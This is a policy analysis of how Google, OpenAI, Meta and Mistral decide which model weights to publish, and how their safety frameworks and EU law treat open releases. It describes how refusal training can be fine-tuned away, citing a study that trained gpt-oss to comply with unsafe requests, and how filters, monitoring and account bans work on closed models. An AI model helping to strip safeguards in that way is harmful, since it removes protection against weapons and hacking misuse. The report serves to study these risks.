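# AI companies that publish some models and keep others closed, and the safety rules for each

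## What changes when a model's weights are published

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. These numbers start out random. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Everything the finished model can do, such as translating a letter or finding a bug in software, depends on these numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Most of what that money buys ends up in the weights, which fit in a set of computer files.

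Anyone who has those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model without help from the company that made it. Desktop computers can be powerful enough. In October 2026, Meta released a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two Apple desktop machines, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

A closed model is one whose weights stay on the developer's servers. Other people use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to those servers and get answers back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta offer both kinds, so each company must decide which safety measures to apply to each kind.

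Many developers and users also fine-tune models, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour or teach it a skill. A law firm might fine-tune a general model to draft contracts. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models through an API, but the training runs on their machines, where their staff can inspect the examples and refuse the job. Someone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it without the company's involvement.

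Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets others use and change it freely. The nearest equivalent for a model would include the training code and at least a full account of the training data, and developers rarely publish either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the recipe for its data. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that, according to Mozilla, released its model's weights, data and training code together. Licences also vary, even within one company. Meta attached limited commercial terms to Muse Spark Open but released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run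 and alter a model.

### One harmful request, sent twice

Suppose a person with some biology training is trying to grow a dangerous bacterium and asks an AI model why one step keeps failing.

In the first case, the model is closed, and the request goes to the developer's servers, attached to an account. A filter, often a small model that classifies text as permitted or forbidden, may block the request before it reaches the main model. If the request gets through, the main model may decline to answer because the developer has taught it to turn down harmful requests, a process called refusal training. If the model answers, another filter can block the reply before it reaches the user. Developers increasingly combine these layers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists both blocking safeguards and monitoring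 among the company's protections.

The developer can also keep a record of each user's questions. One question about a failed culture may look like homework, but forty in a month probably do not, and a developer that notices the pattern can close the account. If someone gets an answer through a trick of wording, the developer can retrain the model or adjust the filter so that the trick stops working for all users at once.

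These measures can all fail. The same Report found that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and a banned user can try to open a new account. Developers also know little about how an answer is used once it leaves their servers. But they have several chances to catch a harmful request, and they can learn from the ones they miss.

In the second case the person downloaded an open-weight model last month. It runs on a machine in the same room, so nobody at the developer sees the request, and no filter checks it unless the person has installed one. The model may still refuse, because refusal training changes the weights that the person downloaded. The person can then reword the question as many times as they like without the developer knowing, or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025)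 at OpenAI further trained a version of the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, while it kept its capabilities on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

When a person runs a published model on their own machine, the developer has no account to close. It may still hear of a problem and publish a safer version, but the person's copy keeps working as before.

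An open-weight model hosted by another company falls between the two cases. Muse Spark Open is available through the APIs of Together AI, Fireworks and several other firms, any of which could filter requests, keep records and ban customers. But those protections depend on the host, and a banned customer can go to another host or download the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, published with that release, warns businesses that they may need to add their own safeguards to match those built into OpenAI's API and products.

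Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This seems more persuasive for fine-tuning than for running, given Meta's two desktop machines. It also applies only to the first person to do the work because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one altered copy can spread to many users. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models are already public.

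### No recall, and free retraining

Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who has them can retrain them. Most of the differences between publishing a model's weights and keeping them closed follow from these two facts.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real obstacle for casual users. It does little to stop determined users, because other people will have saved the files or posted them elsewhere. A company that has built a product on an open-weight model also inherits the model's flaws, and the developer cannot make the company install a corrected version.

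A developer can sell access to a closed model for a while and publish the weights later, as Meta did with Muse Spark, but it cannot take the weights back once they are published. It can therefore quickly correct the mistake of keeping a harmless model closed, but it can never correct the mistake of publishing a dangerous one. Theft could also put a closed model's weights permanently beyond the developer's control, although the Report identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

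Retraining a model costs much less than building one. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing time to change one. Such an attacker might remove the refusals, or even train the model to be better at biology or hacking. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally eroded a model's safety training. So the model that a company tests before release may differ from the one that people later use, and a test that only counts how often the released version refuses will miss this.

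People who disagree about how to handle open-weight models mostly accept both facts. One of the two organisations behind the framework by Tse and colleagues is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concedes that users can often remove the guardrails easily and that the developer has no "kill switch". He still opposes a ban because, he argues, Chinese open-weight models would fill the gap, and he wants the United States to fund safer open models instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the same two facts and prioritises testing models before release for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm.

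People want the weights in large part because of the same features that worry safety researchers. A hospital may choose a downloaded model because no outside company sees what its doctors type. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and speakers of a language with no commercial market can fine-tune a model that its developer would never have adapted for them. A safeguard that depended on the developer monitoring every copy would remove much of the benefit for these users.

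### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Several AI companies have written safety frameworks, in which they promise to put certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. That level is called a capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It focuses on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a threshold called "High" and a more serious one called "Critical".

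A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Each part of that definition narrows it:

- A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. Help that only a trained virologist could use does not count.
- The threat has to be a known one. Helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one falls under Critical.
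- "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the person could have done anyway, and OpenAI measures this against the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a model does not escape the threshold merely because rival chatbots have since begun to give the same help.

When a model crosses the High threshold in this area, OpenAI must protect it against theft to a set standard, and must have misuse safeguards in place before anyone outside the company can use it. At the Critical threshold, the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

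OpenAI has since applied these levels to real models. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from 2025, as High in biology. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company designated Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI can also change the framework, since it is the company's own document. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came near the Critical threshold.

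A threshold describes what a model can do and can in principle be the same for open and closed models, but the safeguards are harder to apply to open ones. A developer can use filters, monitoring and account bans to safeguard a closed model that has reached the High threshold. If it published that model's weights, it could rely only on protections inside the weights, which anyone who has the weights can train away.

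### Four companies that do both

A mixed developer is a company that publishes some models' weights and keeps others closed. Google sells access to its Gemini models and publishes the weights of a separate family called Gemma. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 models through ChatGPT and its API. In August 2025 it also published two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of some models and sells others only as a service. Meta published Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open in 2026 and keeps the weights of other Muse models closed.

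Comparing a company that only sells access with one that only publishes weights reveals little about the effects of openness, because the two usually also differ in staff, budget, national law and attitude to risk. When one company does both, most of these factors stay the same. The same people handle both product lines under the same stated policy, so if they treat an open model differently, its openness is a plausible reason.

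Open models are usually also smaller or older than closed ones, so a developer that gives an open model fewer safeguards may have judged it too weak to need more. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes that model as a version of Muse "distilled" to 30 billion weights, meaning that Meta trained a small model to imitate a larger one. Muse Spark Open is much bigger, but AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta concedes it falls short of Muse Wonder, which the company had released earlier the same week. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, and it still scored below o3, an older closed OpenAI model, on most of OpenAI's own biology tests.

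The cleanest comparison would be between closed and open versions of the same model, and Muse Spark comes close. Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with its weights published, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates. Customers had been able to use the model through Meta's API since 5 August (van Weelie, *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, 2026), and the weights came out ten weeks later. Meta gave the open version additional safety training because its weights would be public, according to the company. Neither size nor age explains that difference, though Meta's announcement does not describe what the extra training involved.

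## How developers choose which models to publish

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 three days after it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, whose weights it did not publish. Google, OpenAI and Mistral divide their models in other ways. A company may keep a model closed because it could help someone do serious harm, or because customers will pay for access to it. Both reasons usually apply most strongly to a company's best model, so it is hard to infer motive from the pattern of releases alone. Executives' statements provide some evidence, as do cases where the two reasons conflict, such as when a company restricts what its paying customers can do.

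### The line-ups in December 2026

In October, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranked Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All four models are closed. The table gives each model's size as its number of weights. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each piece of text, and the table lists that fraction as "active".

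| Company | Latest open models | Latest closed models | Distance in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, about 120 billion and 20 billion; 5 August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026; GPT-6.2 Astra, in use by 20 November | Very wide: gpt-oss already trailed the older o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests |
| Google | Gemma 4, 2.3 to 31 billion; 2 April 2026, with a 12 billion size added on 3 June | Gemini 4, in use by October 2026 | Gemma 4 comes from the research behind Gemini 3, a generation earlier |
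| Mistral | Mistral Large 4, 1 trillion (52 billion active); 29 October 2026 | Large 4 preview, API only, from 6 October 2026; other products sold only as a service | The open Large 4 is the flagship and beats its own preview |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion (42 billion active); 15 October 2026. Muse Glimmer, 30 billion; 10 August 2026 | Muse Wonder, 12 October 2026 | Lambert puts Spark Open behind the best Chinese open models and Wonder near the top of the closed ones |

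OpenAI appears to have published no general-purpose open-weight model since gpt-oss, which Hugging Face announced in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). OpenAI's list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026 includes several GPT-6 models and an image generator, but no open weights. Lambert's survey of the field also suggests this. Before the release of Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, he counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one, a count that a strong new open model from OpenAI would have changed.

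OpenAI kept updating its closed models. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (吴, 2026, *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*). By 20 November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, led a test of robot-arm control, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体, *OpenAI印证了梁文锋的“预言”*).

Gemma 4 had no successor by early December either. In late November, Google DeepMind still described it as its most capable family of open models in its official documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*. The company then built CellGemma, a model that predicts how cells respond to drugs, on Gemma 4 (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*).

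How the open models rank depends on the test. Lambert rated Muse Spark Open above the Large 4 preview overall. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming jobs by typing commands, the finished Large 4 scored 41 percent and Muse Spark Open scored 6 percent, according to a chart published by Mistral.

### Google: small models open, large ones closed

Google divides its models mainly by size. The smallest Gemma 4 models run on phones without an internet connection, and the larger ones suit the graphics cards in ordinary workstations. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents the size added in June as a model for laptops. Gemini runs on Google's servers. Google's *Gemma 4* says the open models "complement" Gemini, giving developers both open and proprietary tools. A developer could, for instance, use Gemma for routine work on a phone and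 pay for Gemini for harder questions.

A size limit suits both motives because small models tend to be less capable, which makes them less dangerous and less of a threat to a paid product. But size is only a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reports that the 31-billion-parameter model scored 84.3 percent on the hardest part of GPQA, the science test, while the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model scored 42.4 percent. Some of the gain comes from the newer model's ability to reason at length before it answers, which anyone who downloads the model also gets.

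The same source compares models on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In April 2026, Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, had a rating of 1451. A Qwen model from Alibaba with nearly thirteen times as many weights had 1450, and the larger gpt-oss model had 1354. On this kind of scale, Gemma's 97-point lead over gpt-oss means that voters would prefer its answer about 64 percent of the time. A company that limited itself to 31 billion weights could therefore publish a far more capable model each year without changing its rule.

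Google may have considered publishing a larger Gemma 4 model. A Reddit user, cgs019283, noticed in *Will Gemma 4 124B MoE open as well?* that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, seemed to have deleted a mention of a 124-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from a social media post. The user guessed that the model had outperformed one of Google's cheaper Gemini models. That would be a commercial reason to withhold it, but the deletion could equally reflect a safety concern, an unfinished model or a mistake in the post.

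In its launch material, Google describes the split between open Gemma and closed Gemini models as a response to developers' needs. It also states that Gemma 4 goes through the same security protocols as its proprietary models, but this does not explain why no Gemma 4 model is larger than 31 billion parameters. Google's stated reasons do not show whether it is acting out of caution or to protect Gemini's sales.

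### Meta: the older model open, the newest one closed

For years Meta gave away its best models. Its Llama family, which began in February 2023, brought it influence, while rivals took more of the revenue by selling access (Fortune, 2026). Meta later fell behind Anthropic and OpenAI and began developing a closed model, Muse Spark, according to *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer.

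Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave Bloomberg a different explanation. According to Particle.news' summary, *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, he said that Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary after flagging elevated risks, including biological ones, during early training. The two explanations can both be true, since a company that has fallen behind and wants to earn money from its next model may also have safety concerns about it.

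Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model in more than a year, on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta compressed each weight to four bits, which cut the memory the model needs from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, little enough for a personal computer. In Meta's own tests, it roughly matched the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and a similar Qwen model, beating them on half of about two dozen benchmarks. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay promising more open models soon. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta's independent directors would get authority over the safety criteria for future releases.

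Glimmer follows Google's approach of opening a small model. In October, Meta instead divided its models by age and capability. It launched Muse Wonder on 12 October without saying whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Three days later, it published Muse Spark Open, and Wang answered the question about Wonder's weights.

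*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a one-sentence explanation given to Bloomberg that Meta will generally not open-source its most powerful models because of "both safety and capabilities". The speaker added that Meta intends to keep releasing good open models.

Of Wang's two reasons, "safety" is clear enough, but "capabilities" has at least two readings. He may have meant dangerous capabilities, which would repeat the safety reason, or he may have meant that Meta does not want to lose its lead to competitors. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, paraphrases the reasons as "security and performance", which suggests the second reading but is still a paraphrase of the same remark. Wang's "generally" also leaves room for exceptions, and his statement does not specify a level of ability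 at which Meta would refuse to publish.

The history of Muse Spark makes the safety reason harder to assess. If Meta kept the first version closed because of the early risks, something changed before October. Meta says the open version met its own framework's thresholds for release. The extra safety training cannot fully justify the release, since users can train it away. Further testing may have reassured the company, or Chinese competition may have made it less willing to wait. It is unclear from the public statements which mattered more.

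According to Constantin, Meta had not decided in September whether to publish the newer Muse Spark 1.3, and in October it published a different model, Muse Spark Open. The two share the same base model, according to the PyTorch announcement. A base model is the model before the later training that shapes its behaviour and skills, so anyone who downloads Spark Open already has much of what went into 1.3. A safety argument for keeping 1.3 closed would have to rest on whatever its later training added. A commercial argument is easier to make, because customers pay for those improvements.

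About five weeks before Wang's statement, Zuckerberg told the Sources podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. Constantin calls this close to the opposite of Wang's policy. That may be slightly unfair, since a company can release a model to paying customers without publishing its weights, as Meta did with Muse Wonder. Still, a model that only Meta can run would do little to reassure someone worried about a few companies controlling the best AI.

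Safety and revenue both seem to have influenced Meta's choices. Meta lost little revenue by publishing Spark 1.2 once Wonder was available, and keeping Wonder closed let it keep earning income from the model and monitor its users.

### Mistral: the same model on different terms

Mistral has often distinguished more between customers than between models. In 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2, its flagship at the time, for research and non-commercial use only. Willison points out in *Mistral Large 2* that businesses had to pay for the API. Safety cannot explain this arrangement, because someone planning to misuse the model could download it as easily as a scientist could and was less likely to respect the terms. The restriction affected only law-abiding companies that might otherwise have used the model for free.

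Mistral has also sold some models only as services, including Mistral Medium 3, which it launched in May 2025 without publishing the weights. That December it published Mistral Large 3 and three small models called Ministral 3, which The Decoder lists at 3, 8 and 14 billion weights. Keeping a "Medium" model closed while publishing a "Large" one is the reverse of what a rule based on danger would suggest. Revenue is the simpler explanation, because a mid-priced model that many businesses want can earn more as a service than a very large one that few can run.

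With Mistral Large 4 the company opened its flagship again, after a wait. The model became available through the API on 6 October 2026, and Mistral had already scheduled the weights for 27 October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*. Three days into the preview, the French site Le Recul complained in Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) that the announcement used the term "open-weight" six times while Mistral's documentation listed both weights and licence as "Coming soon". On 17 October Lambert still described the weights as unreleased. They came out on 29 October, two days behind schedule, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Le Chonk* (2026) confirms. ("Le Chonk" is the model's nickname.)

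Mistral spent the three weeks finishing the model, using feedback from preview customers and more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28 to 41 percent. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the early testers were governments and businesses, and that they asked for more control over how long the model thinks. Mistral added two settings for shorter thinking.

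Safety seems to have had little to do with Mistral's delay in publishing the model. Mistral reports that refusals of harmful hacking requests rose from 95 percent in the preview to 97 percent in the final version. But it set the publication date before doing the work behind that increase, which suggests it had already decided the model was safe enough to publish. The preview let Mistral charge for a model that nobody else could yet host, although the sources do not show how much that was worth.

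Mistral also advertises a skill that makes other companies cautious. Large 4 scored 79 percent on a test of finding, reproducing and patching memory flaws in real software, and some customers already use it to look for ways to break into their own applications. Mistral presents this as help for defenders and stresses that the model does such work without needless refusals, but finding and reproducing flaws is also much of an attacker's work. Large 4 is well behind OpenAI's Astra in general capability, so Mistral's decision to publish it does not show that the company would publish a model as capable as Astra.

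### OpenAI: one open release, after a delay

OpenAI first planned to publish gpt-oss in June 2025 but postponed it twice. Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the first delay by saying that the research team had done something unexpected and worth waiting for. In July he announced the second, writing that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas because it could not pull the weights back once they were out. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the model, also attributed the delay to safety.

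These are OpenAI's own accounts, but there are reasons to believe them. The misuse research by Wallace and colleagues is the kind of work a company would do during such a delay. Postponing an announced release was also embarrassing and brought no obvious income. Among the four companies, gpt-oss is therefore the clearest case of safety affecting an open release, though it affected the date and not the choice of model. The delay does not explain why OpenAI opened a model weaker than o3, or why it has apparently opened no general model since.

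The safety reason for keeping Astra closed is easier to see. OpenAI judges that the model, if suitably equipped, can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help. According to 吴, OpenAI first offered it to business customers in a "trusted access" programme and widened access over the following days. It also placed tighter limits on some of the advanced hacking abilities. At list prices of $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text), OpenAI lost sales for each customer it restricted. A company that cared only about revenue would not have imposed those limits, except perhaps to avoid a scandal. OpenAI could not enforce any of them if it published the weights.

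OpenAI keeps its whole GPT-6 range closed, not only Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as Astra, and OpenAI describes it as having "near-Astra intelligence". If that includes hacking ability, the case against publishing Sol is similar to the case against publishing Astra. If it doesn't, revenue is the more likely reason for keeping Sol closed. OpenAI's image generator is closed too, and a threshold for cyberattacks could hardly be the reason. The evidence doesn't show how much caution contributes to OpenAI's decision to keep the models below Astra closed.

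### What a company gains by publishing weights

Companies give away models that are expensive to build partly to reach more developers. In a 2026 developer survey published by Mozilla, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. A company that offers both kinds can hope that someone who starts with its free model will later pay for a stronger one. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced in August that Gemma had passed a billion downloads. Automated systems can download the same files many times, so this isn't a count of users, but it still indicates heavy use.

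Wide use of a model does not by itself earn its developer money. Llama, for example, spread widely, and Meta still turned to closed models. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap Mozilla attributes to tooling. Many developers who try an open model are therefore not yet running a product on it.

Cloud computing offers a more direct return. Google Cloud offered Gemma 4 to business customers on the day of its release and stressed that they could keep their data within secure boundaries (Seroter, 2026). The model is free, but customers pay to run it on Google's machines. Google Cloud also offers Meta's Muse Spark Open, so Google can earn money from Meta's weights as well. Meta can earn money from Spark Open too, because a company that deploys it and takes in more than $20 million a month needs a separate licence. Lambert notes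 that other developers use such clauses to obtain a share of what hosting firms earn. Mistral sells computing and hosting and helps customers adapt its models. These examples do not show how much money open weights bring in.

Competition with China gives American and European companies another reason to publish models. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on it had open weights, and seven of those eight came from Chinese companies, according to Mozilla. In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook Google in the number of requests. These figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic and probably overstate the share of open models, since large companies often buy closed ones directly. Even so, a Western company that publishes no models leaves developers who use open models to its rivals.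 According to Constantin, Wang expects open models to power most AI worldwide and wants them to come from the United States. Lambert gives some grounds for optimism about that goal, saying that Western open models attract far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance.

Alibaba, one of those Chinese competitors, also publishes many of its Qwen models and keeps others closed. Google DeepMind's April comparison includes open Qwen models with 27, 122 and 397 billion weights. Alibaba has sold others, such as Qwen3-Max from September 2025, only through its API. The split looks much like the American ones, with the top model reserved for paying customers. Alibaba has an obvious commercial reason for it because it runs a large cloud business, but the same split would also suit a company worried about misuse of its strongest model.

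Some governments and businesses want AI that no foreign company can switch off or inspect, so they want the weights themselves. Mistral promises institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI" and stresses that it trained Large 4 on European infrastructure. Google DeepMind recommends Gemma 4 to "sovereign organizations". The consultancy Booz Allen, which tested Large 4, praised the option of running it for clients with strict rules about where their data may be stored. Constantin reports that the chairman of Alibaba, a Chinese company, told an audience in Turin in October that open source was Europe's only route to independence.

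This demand partly explains why Mistral publishes its flagship model while the three American companies do not publish theirs. A ministry that fears dependence on a foreign supplier has little use for a model that runs only on that supplier's servers.

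## What company frameworks and EU law say about open release

Google, OpenAI and Meta have written frameworks for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. These are more precise than executives' remarks about open models, though not always on the points that matter. Google's framework contains an explicit exception for open weights. OpenAI's has no such exception but calls for extra testing before the company publishes a model, and Meta's lists open release as one of several ways to deploy a model. In Europe, the companies must also follow the EU's AI Act, which spares open models some of the paperwork, except for the largest ones.

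### Google's exception for open weights

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, sets out Google's current rules. They cover three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning changing people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. A further category covers AI that speeds up AI research or might escape human control.

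Google sets at least one Critical Capability Level in each area, the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm without precautions. For weapons, a model reaches this level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to raise the expected severe harm above what it would be in a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. So far Google has set these for weapons and for loss of human control.

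If a model reaches none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable and may go ahead with it. The same rule applies whether the company plans to sell access to the model or publish its weights.

A model that reaches a misuse threshold has to meet two conditions before Google can release it to the public:

- **Deployment condition.** Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level.
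- **Security condition.** Google must protect the weights against theft and tampering to a recommended standard. Alternatively, it can judge that the existing security is adequate, or that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

The exception for open release is therefore an alternative way to meet the security condition. Google needs an exception of this kind to publish a model at a threshold, since guarding files that anyone can download makes no sense. But the exception does not affect the deployment condition, which Google describes as "required" for external deployment. The glossary defines external deployment as release to anyone outside Google, which includes publishing weights.

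As worded, the exception removes only the requirement to secure a model's weights, and it applies if Google thinks the benefits of publishing the model are large enough. Google must still find that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

The exception is loose in other respects. Google does not define the benefits, explain how to compare them with the risks, name the people who make the comparison or promise to publish the result. The exception also applies at every level of danger. For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, Google recommends level 4 on a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and warns that unrestricted access could be catastrophic. The exception covers even this model. Google seems very unlikely to use it there, but the text would allow Google to treat the security condition as met.

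### How an open model could meet the deployment condition

Google guards its model weights because, according to its framework, releasing them may enable "the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". Most of the safeguards Google lists for deployment, such as monitoring and account moderation, work only while Google runs the model, so they would not cover copies run by others.

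If a future Gemma model reached the Critical level for weapons, Google would have to estimate the risk left after its safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that this risk is acceptably low.

Google could cite a high refusal rate and good resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering. But it can also consider the chance that someone will deactivate the safeguards, and that chance is high for a published model. The scale of the release would also count against the model, because Google treats small, private deployments as less risky than large, public ones.

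Google accepts weaker safeguards where attempts at misuse are rare, so a record of few attempts would help the case for open release. But there would be little such history for a model with a new level of ability, and it would be hard to collect any after release from copies running on other people's machines.

Google's most promising argument would be that a new Gemma adds little risk because another company has already published an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Without such a model, Gemma's weights would need built-in safeguards that survive retraining. The rules thus make it hard for Google to be the first company to publish a model at a given threshold, but much easier once another company has done so.

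A Gemma model might also fall outside the framework's main testing requirement. Version 3.1 requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first external release of a new "frontier" model. To qualify as one, a model must, among other things, have general abilities that come near or exceed those of Google's other models. As Gemini improves, an open model can become much more capable and still be too far behind Gemini to qualify. Google "may" check whether a model behind the frontier needs a full assessment, but it doesn't commit to doing so. One could argue either way about whether Gemma 4 meets the definition.

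### The rules in force when Gemma 4 came out

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, fifteen days before version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out. Version 3.0 (2025), from the previous September, was still in force. It contained the same exception for open weights and also placed it under the security condition.

The important difference is that version 3.1 dropped the words "for example". Under version 3.0, Google would accept the risk of a model at a misuse threshold "if, for example," the model met the deployment and security conditions. Read literally, the conditions were only examples of what might make a release acceptable, and Google could have relied on other grounds. Without "for example", the conditions read as requirements.

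Version 3.0 also had no Tracked Capability Levels, so a model that could help with a significant but not severe weapons attack met no threshold and could go ahead without further conditions. Version 3.1 is stricter on both points. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, notes that version 3.1 was the only update Google DeepMind had not announced with a press release.

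The two versions of the framework treat a model below every threshold the same way. The changes would affect Gemma 4 only if it had reached a Critical level or one of the lower levels added after its first sizes came out. The 12-billion-weight model was released on 3 June, so version 3.1 applied to it.

### OpenAI: extra testing but no exception

The latest published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be Version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI was still applying it in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

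OpenAI's framework mentions the release of weights in three places, one of which is a rule about testing. OpenAI tries to measure everything an attacker could get out of a model, and it adjusts its methods to the access people will have. Its example is "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". This example is the framework's basis for the misuse training that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss.

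OpenAI's framework lists publishing the weights of a model already in use as an example of a significant change in deployment. If the change means that the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply, the model needs a new review. So if OpenAI decided to publish o3's weights, it could not simply rely on a report that assumed everyone would use o3 through the company's servers.

The remaining mention is in an appendix on safeguards, where releasing weights is one of several kinds of access that OpenAI might grant to only some users. That would suit giving a trusted laboratory a copy of a model while everyone else uses the API, but it has little to do with offering the weights for public download.

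Unlike Google's exception, none of these passages lets OpenAI weigh the benefits of openness against the need for security. Before release, a model at the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a model that anyone can download, OpenAI would have to show that users could not get that help even by fine-tuning the model.

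A High model also needs security controls, including strictly limited access, and the framework has no exception for weights that OpenAI chooses to publish. Taken literally, this nearly bans publishing a High model, although the framework contains no explicit ban. OpenAI can relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival has released a comparable model without them. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release and can accept any remaining risk, but the board can reverse that decision.

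In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

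The newer document has no separate rule for open weights either. OpenAI promises to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards, and to protect "unreleased model weights" with encryption and access controls. Much like Google's exception, the word "unreleased" means that the duty to protect the weights ends when OpenAI publishes them. OpenAI must still reduce risk to an acceptable level before release.

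### Meta and Mistral

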